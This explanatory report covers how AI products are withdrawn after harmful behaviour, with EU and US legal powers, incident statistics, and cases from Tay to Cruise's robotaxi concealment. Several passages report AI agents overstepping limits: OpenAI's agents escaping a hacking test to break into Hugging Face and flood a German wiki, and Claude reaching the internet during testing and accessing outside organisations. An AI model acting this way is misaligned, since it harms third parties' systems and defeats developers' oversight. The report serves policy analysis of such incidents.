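# Withdrawing an AI product after unlawful or dangerous behaviour: precedents and incentives

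## What it means to withdraw an AI product

Withdrawing an AI product means taking it off the market or stopping people from using it, usually after its behaviour has been unlawful or put someone at risk. A company may do this voluntarily or because a regulator or court orders it. The measures range from disabling a single feature in one country to destroying a model.

An early and well-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company had designed it to imitate the speech of a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Some users set out to teach it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began sending them to others. Many of the worst tweets were phrases that users had told Tay to repeat, but it also produced offensive replies without such an instruction. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that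 it was made up. Microsoft deleted individual tweets at first, then took the account offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

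Tay was easier to switch off than most later products. It was an experimental research project (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*), so Microsoft gave up no sales by ending it, and no other business had built a service on top of it. Microsoft ran the program itself, and the public held no copies. Anyone could also see the fault by reading the tweets. Even so, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing on 30 March. It tweeted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, sending the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, until the company took it down again. Tay never returned, but Microsoft released a successor, Zo, that December.

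### The forms of withdrawal

Most responses to a faulty AI product are much milder than what Microsoft did with Tay. The mildest is a restriction, which keeps the product on the market but limits who can use it, how much, or for what. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists ways to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users, cap the number of outputs per hour, filter what the model produces, reduce the amount of text it can handle at once, or forbid high-stakes uses. The choice depends on the danger. Filters suit a model that might give out designs for biological or chemical weapons, while a cap on outputs slows down someone mass-producing misinformation.

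O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises the hourly limit on its model. Users discover that the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists later find such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts that limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls. The scenario assumes a well-prepared company, with a monitoring team, a plan for this kind of misuse and a list of customers who cannot do without the model.

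A rollback replaces the faulty version of a model or program with an earlier one. Users keep a working product but lose whatever the new version added. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault and the developer can still run it.

A suspension removes a product temporarily, and the company may bring it back once it has met certain conditions. In 2023 OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after the national data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored the service that spring after fixing several of the violations. Because users elsewhere were unaffected, the suspension in Italy was also a restriction on the product as a whole.

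A recall deals with products that users already have. The owner returns the product, or the manufacturer disables it or repairs it for free. Software repairs are often sent over the internet, so the owner may keep a recalled car or device throughout. Such a recall can inconvenience the owner less than a week's suspension of an online service, so the ranking from mild to strong is only rough.

The most extreme form of permanent removal that O'Brien and colleagues include is destroying the model and its associated components. Removal can come very quickly when the product is one feature of a larger service. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Google's AI feature for Google Earth lasted a day and Meta's photo tool for Instagram lasted a week. Whether a removal is permanent may become clear only later. Microsoft spoke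 of bringing Tay back but never did. The technology news site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after readers had found errors in them, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

Finally, a developer can cancel a product before release, as OpenAI did when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is the strongest form of withdrawal in the sense that the public never encounters the product, and the only one that takes nothing away from existing users.

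### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives two of these words narrower meanings. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "withdrawal" as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A "recall" is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers (the companies and public bodies that use it), take it out of service, or disable it. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, not its success, so a measure that reaches only half of the systems in use can still be a recall.

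The distinction suits physical goods, which may be in a shop or already in a customer's home. It fits less well when customers use a model over the internet, because a developer that shuts down its servers cuts off new and existing customers at once. The definition of recall also mentions only systems that have reached deployers, and under the Act a person who uses an AI system for purely private purposes is not a deployer. Read literally, the definition covers a hospital's diagnostic software but not an app that someone uses privately on their phone.

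EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both definitions are unchanged in the amended *Article 3*. Below, "withdrawal" has its everyday meaning of any removal from the market, except in discussion of the AI Act, where it has the Act's narrower meaning.

### The supply chain

Who can withdraw an AI product depends on who controls it, and several parties are usually involved. The developer builds the model. The EU AI Act calls this company the "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a model and then markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the model in its own work or in a service for its customers. The Act calls a company that integrates a model into its own AI system a "downstream provider"; such companies count as deployers here when the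 model comes from someone else. A shop or an app store may pass the product on to the user. One company can fill several of these roles, as Microsoft did with Tay.

The company using an AI model, the app store and the model's developer can each withdraw only the part they control. An airline can take a misleading chatbot off its website while the underlying model continues to serve other companies. An app store can stop new downloads, but this does not by itself remove the app from phones that already have it. The developer can shut down the model, but this stops every product that depends on it, including those that never did any harm. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write the right to restrict or shut down a model into their contracts, and to arrange fallback systems in advance with customers in safety-critical fields.

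Withdrawal depends just as much on how the product reaches its users. A hosted model runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company, so the developer can restrict it or switch it off within minutes. If the model runs inside a car, toy or medical device that someone else owns, the manufacturer has to get the device back or send an update, which requires a connection and sometimes the owner's consent. Copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, stay in use after the developer stops offering it. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that a developer or another upstream company can control through an interface, and they call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. They also warn that a developer may host its own model but have given a partner a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.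 If the developer then shuts down its own version, the partner's copy keeps running.

### How often a restriction or withdrawal follows an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues tried to count the responses to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries, each consisting of one press article, from three public collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read the articles and listed the steps that people or organisations had taken after each incident. It found no response, or no AI incident, in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error eliminated nine more. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32.

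The list builds on an earlier one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which has 23 labels in four categories: governance, technical safeguards, operations and transparency. The earlier list describes precautions an organisation can plan in advance and does not separately cover lawsuits, fines or denials. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore added nine labels and four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory actions, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. Withdrawals belong mainly to the corrective and restrictive category, which has one label for limits on the system itself, such as removing a feature or taking a service offline, and another for limits on its use, such as a halt in one country or a pause in a rollout.

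The table shows the percentage of classified entries that include each kind of response, as a range from the lowest to the highest figure among the three collections. The percentages do not add up to 100 because an entry can have several labels.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
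| Restriction or withdrawal | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial and market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3.3–4.4% |

Restrictions and withdrawals thus appear in roughly 20 to 25 percent of the entries that report any response, and in roughly 14 to 18 percent of all 9,705 entries.

The true share of withdrawals could be well below this, because the category is broad. The researchers' examples include OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers personal questions and to remind users to take breaks, which withdrew nothing. But the category also leaves out some real withdrawals. Removals from app stores and the decision of several technology companies in 2020 to stop selling facial recognition to the police count as market measures instead. Some labels are also wrong. Neither CNET entry received a restriction label, although CNET's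 parent company had paused the AI-written articles. An entry about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his sons did receive one, because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended a news summary tool in the UK.

The number is also uncertain when people do the labelling. Two people labelled a sample of 300 entries without seeing each other's answers or the model's. One found a restriction of the system in 39 entries, the other in 56, and the model in 50. Across all labels, the model agreed with each person more closely than the two people agreed with each other. All three were given only the names of the labels, not the definitions.

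The researchers also traced five groups of cases in detail, among them lawyers who filed invented citations from ChatGPT and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a discount fare. The articles on these five groups did not report that any developer had taken the model at fault off the market. Courts fined the lawyers, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

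A sample of press articles has limits that better labelling would not fix. Journalists hear about lawsuits and fines more easily than changes inside a company, and a developer that rolls back a model overnight may leave no public trace. Articles often report what a company has promised, and promises get the same labels as completed actions. Each entry is based on a single article, so it leaves out anything that happened after publication, and one incident can be counted more than once. The Air Canada case, for example, is in all three collections. The shares also do not separate voluntary withdrawals from those a regulator ordered. The suspension of ChatGPT in Italy counts both as a restriction and as regulatory action. Popchanovska and colleagues did not examine whether any of the responses reduced harm. They consider the figure for avoidance and denial too low, because newspapers rarely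 have anything to report when a company stays silent about a known danger and keeps selling.

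## Who can order a withdrawal, and the penalties for refusing

No authority in the European Union or the United States can order every kind of AI product off the market. Who can act depends on the product and the law it has broken. In the EU, the AI Act gives this power mainly to national regulators for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission has the power for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many of these products. Data protection authorities can also stop a company from using personal data, which a chatbot can hardly avoid using. The United States has recall laws for vehicles, medical devices and consumer goods, but no equivalent for chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, relies instead on its general power against unfair and deceptive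 business practices.

The table compares these powers. Where it gives both an amount in euros and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, the maximum penalty is normally the higher of the two.

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Speed | Maximum fine | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 (AI systems) | National authorities; the Commission's AI Office for some systems | A system that poses a risk and breaks the Act | At most 15 working days to comply, once the evaluation is over | €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | No known order |
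| AI Act, Article 93 (general-purpose models) | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period; interim measures in urgent cases | €15 million or 3% | Requests for information only |
| EU data protection law | National data protection authorities | Unlawful use of personal data | Immediate | €20 million or 4% | Replika, ChatGPT, DeepSeek |
| US vehicle recall | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Safety defect or breach of a safety standard | Often months or years | About $139 million for a related series of violations | Manufacturers' own recalls of driving software |
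| US medical device recall | Food and Drug Administration | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Immediate stop to sales, then a hearing | $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation | No known order |
| US consumer product recall | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Substantial risk of injury | After a hearing, unless the company agrees | $17.15 million for a related series of violations | No known order |
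| US consumer protection law | FTC | Unfair or deceptive practice | Usually a settlement after a long investigation | Usually none for a first breach; $53,088 for each violation of an order | Everalbum, WW, Rite Aid |

### Orders against AI systems in the EU

Article 79 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for AI systems. Each member state has at least one market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The evaluation has no deadline, so the whole procedure can take much longer.

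If a company ignores the order, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, this period is 30 days.

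The European Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, is in charge of some of the best-known products. Under the amended *Article 75*, in the Commission's edition, it alone supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include medical devices and systems that police forces or banks provide. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, gives the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office may take up to four months to say whether it will.

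The Act also requires companies to act without an order. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, the provider of a high-risk system must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, lending and medical devices.

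This duty does not apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that EU lawmakers postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in July 2026. Standalone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI safety components in regulated products such as toys and medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

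Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, so national authorities can already order withdrawals. But they have few rules to enforce this way until the high-risk obligations begin. The main ones are the prohibitions and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and this ban could lead to early withdrawals. According to Cooley, it covers apps sold for that purpose and also any system that users can readily get to produce such images, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore be illegal, and products already on sale are not exempt.

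### Orders against general-purpose models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have also applied since 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone them. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from the developer, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model and demand access to it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

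The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measures. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its basic obligations, such as documentation. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This last measure is the most drastic, but the article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate, not that an evaluation come first. That leaves the Commission much discretion and gives the developer plenty to dispute in court.

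Although the Act calls these measures "requests", a company can be fined for ignoring one. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is the same for refusing to withdraw a model as for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation, but the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the amount.

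An order would probably come only after long talks with the developer. The AI Office has held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, and the European Commission describes these as its first tool of choice, with its formal powers held in reserve. The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure under Article 93. If a developer whose model poses a systemic risk offers adequate commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Patrick Cornelißen, a writer on AI, expects that such a dialogue will usually come first (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The law does not require one, and the Commission has not yet issued an order that would show what it does in practice. Developers have a strong reason to promise repairs during the dialogue, since an accepted promise keeps the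 model on the market.

Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and it can act before opening formal proceedings.

Fines take longer. The Commission must first give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. It has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

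### The Commission and the escaped agents

After OpenAI's agents had repeatedly interfered with other organisations' systems, a journalist asked the Commission whether the AI Act offered any remedy. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. "In extreme cases", it could restrict, withdraw or even recall the models. Cornelißen, who quotes the reply from the news agency AFP, considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls in connection with specific incidents.

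By then the Commission had taken only the first formal step, which was to request information. In late August it had sent requests to more than 30 developers, mainly those the AI Office was not already in informal contact with. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that Claude reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

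Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

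The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission maintains that developers of the most advanced models must manage risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. On that view, a model's escape from a test can be evidence that its developer failed to assess risk, even if the model has never been on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Tech Policy Press that there was no clear consensus. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gori points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

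Even if the Commission is right about the duty, a withdrawal would be a poor remedy for this kind of failure. It stops the supply of a model to customers, but the developer could keep running the model in its own tests, which is where the agents escaped. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He suggested that regulators consider measures aimed at the cause, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, believes the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs more staff, expertise and political backing to use them.

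### Data protection orders in Italy

European regulators have already used data protection law to remove AI products from use. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can limit or ban a company's use of personal data while still investigating. The order formally applies to the data use rather than the product, but a chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a company that obeys usually has to block the service in that country.

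Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its first such order against a chatbot on 2 February 2023. It told the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately through its virtual companion, Replika, and to report within 20 days on what it had done. The Garante found that the app had no effective age check, gave children unsuitable replies and posed risks to emotionally vulnerable people. In June 2023 it suspended the order on condition that Luka improve its privacy notice and put an age check on registration, among other things. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the age checks were still inadequate.

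On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country the next day. Ten days before the order, a software fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no valid legal basis for training its models on personal data, did not inform the people whose data it used, and did not check users' ages.

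On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had to:

- explain publicly how it used personal data, including for training;
- let people object to that use, and have false information about them corrected or deleted;
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, instead of a contract with the user;
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

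OpenAI had until 30 September to introduce a proper age verification system. It restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. The conditions were specific and mostly easy to meet, and none required OpenAI to retrain or replace the model. OpenAI also had a strong reason to act quickly, because it could not serve a large European country until the service was restored.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate, said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the block had ended. The fine therefore cost OpenAI only its legal expenses, while the block had led to changes in the product within a month.

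DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. In January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind its chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected this and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek had not agreed to a list of changes that would let it return. An authority has much less power over a company without an office or assets in the EU, because it may be unable to collect a fine.

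### Recall powers in the United States

The US Congress has created recall powers for particular kinds of products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles that have a safety defect, including one in software, or that do not meet a federal safety standard. The agency must first investigate and give the manufacturer a chance to respond, and it may have to defend its final decision in court. Manufacturers nearly always start a recall themselves before the agency orders one. They have done so for faulty driving software, sometimes under heavy pressure from the agency.

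The Food and Drug Administration can act more quickly on medical devices, a category that includes some diagnostic software. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distributing it at once and to tell doctors to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and the agency can then extend the order to a recall. For most household goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a repair, replacement or refund if a product creates a substantial risk of injury. The commission must hold a hearing first unless the company agrees.

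None of these laws fits a chatbot that people use through a website. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical goods, so it could more easily act against a talking toy than against the same language model online. The Food and Drug Administration could act only if the chatbot counted as a medical device. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it therefore used export controls, which were made for a different purpose (see the section on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 below).

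### Deletion orders and bans by the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has come closest to withdrawing AI products under general consumer law. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can negotiate a settlement that requires the company to delete data, destroy models or stop using a technology. A company that breaks the settlement faces a fine for each violation.

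Everalbum, a Californian company with an app for storing photos, agreed to such a settlement in 2021. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology it sold to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and also the models and algorithms it had developed with them. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep the commercial benefit of the violation.

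The FTC applied the same remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022. WW's app Kurbo offered weight-loss advice to children, and the agency alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. It also paid a $1.5 million fine, which was possible because a children's privacy law allows fines for a first breach.

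In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, but the system produced thousands of false matches. Because of these errors, employees followed customers, searched them or called the police on them. The false matches were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had made from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. The ban covered Rite Aid's use of the technology but did not stop its suppliers from selling it to other shops.

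These cases show that the FTC can act against a model itself, but the remedy depends on the agency's priorities as well as the law. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, alleging that it could flood the market with fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set this order aside as an unjustified burden on innovation.

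The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). To win a case, the FTC would have to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, not only that its model is dangerous.

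### Proposals for a power to block a model

Congress was considering a more direct power in late 2026, but its supporters disagreed about how easily the government should be able to use it. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the passage on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

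The requirement of an imminent catastrophe would exclude most of the products in this report. Replika's unsuitable replies to children and Rite Aid's false matches harmed people without threatening a catastrophe. The government would also have to convince a judge before the model went offline. In the EU, the Commission can impose interim measures itself, leaving the developer to challenge them in court.

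## Finding out that a product is dangerous, and reporting it

Regulators can use these powers only against faults they know about. A company usually learns of a fault in its product first, from its own logs and engineers. Regulators then depend on the company to tell them, or on someone else to discover the fault.

### How faults come to light

A developer's own monitoring is fast and detailed, but it can miss what happens outside the developer's service. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began filling a dormant German wiki with their messages. The company's leaders knew about it for weeks before they said anything publicly, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, suggests watching public forums for unusual patterns of use.

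Users notice faults that are obvious from a single output, such as Tay's tweets or the errors in CNET's articles. They are less likely to notice a pattern, because each person sees only their own conversations. The Code requires developers to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and to look for incidents in the media, research papers and public databases (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)).

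Outside testers can find a fault before it hurts anyone, as they did with the AI teddy bear Kumma. But they can test only what they can access, which rarely includes models that a developer uses internally. Journalists tend to get involved later and are better placed to check a company's account. After a robotaxi accident in San Francisco, Vice reported on an email in which an executive had left out the worst part.

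Rivals and victims may have the skills to investigate. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken in, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Official investigators can demand evidence that rivals and victims cannot get, but they usually need a complaint, a news story or a company's report before they start.

### Legal duties to report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since passed their own laws. The table lists the main European and American reporting duties, including an older one for automated vehicles.

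| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on national law |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
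| NHTSA crash reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | 5 days for the most serious crashes since June 2025; previously 1 day | About $139 million for a related series of violations |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

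Under Article 73, companies must report serious incidents to the national authorities (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025)). They will probably file few reports until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin.

Article 55 is already enforceable. The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, but the Code does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report must describe the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and the company's response. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

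The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Because this definition requires actual harm, a near miss does not count, although the Code expects developers to consider near misses when they assess risks.

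OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the wiki anyway, as the Commission confirmed in September 2026. Hennis doubts that the Act required this report, since nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be.

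The state laws have an even higher threshold. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

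The breach may not meet all these conditions. OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills, but it is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or used every available means to solve the task. It is also hard to prove that one break-in, with limited financial damage, made a catastrophe materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would need the unreported information to decide whether the company had to report it. Even when the laws apply, they require companies to report little more than the date and a short summary.

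### The Cruise accident

General Motors (GM) owned about 79 percent of Cruise, a robotaxi company. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

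Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. By 6:28 they had a 45-second video of it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meeting with officials, and it was described in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue".

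Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the news coverage, which at first blamed their car and left out the other driver. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging and told them the car had stopped immediately after the impact. It continued to do so into the afternoon of 3 October, although it knew by then that this claim was false.

With officials, Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. Its staff did not bring up the dragging themselves, so what each agency learned depended largely on the internet connection:

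- **NHTSA.** The connection was poor, and the engineer showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed. Cruise sent the agency the full video that day, but its written reports of 3 and 11 October did not mention the dragging. The first complete report followed on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.
- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).** Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled showing the full video. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic examination of the engineer's computer could not settle the matter.
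- **San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments.** The video played properly. The officials saw the car move with the woman underneath, asked about it, and watched the video as many as six times.
- **California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).** A Cruise employee described the accident by phone without mentioning the dragging. Cruise sent the video on 19 October. Its written answers said that the car had tried to pull over, but not that it had dragged anyone.

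The DMV found out about the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a different video, without the camera angles that best showed the movement, and uploaded the 45-second version only after officials objected. Two employees gave Quinn Emanuel second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one of them recalled the words "we dodged a bullet".

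On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations in California, saying that the car's behaviour was unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. The order came on the day GM reported its quarterly earnings (Fortune (2024)). Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere within days, and on 2 November it filed a recall of the software in 950 vehicles. It had written an update that would have kept the car still after the collision, and promised to install it before driverless service resumed.

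Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff the following month. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, GM stopped funding it and redirected the work towards driver assistance for private cars.

### What the crash and the concealment cost

The clearest costs of the crash itself are the recall and the settlement with the pedestrian, which was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise also paid three penalties for what it had told officials, or failed to tell them:

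- $112,500 to California in June 2024, to settle the CPUC's case (the company had first offered $75,000);
- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, for the incomplete crash reports;
- a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, for a false report to NHTSA.

These add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a fifth of the reported settlement with the pedestrian.

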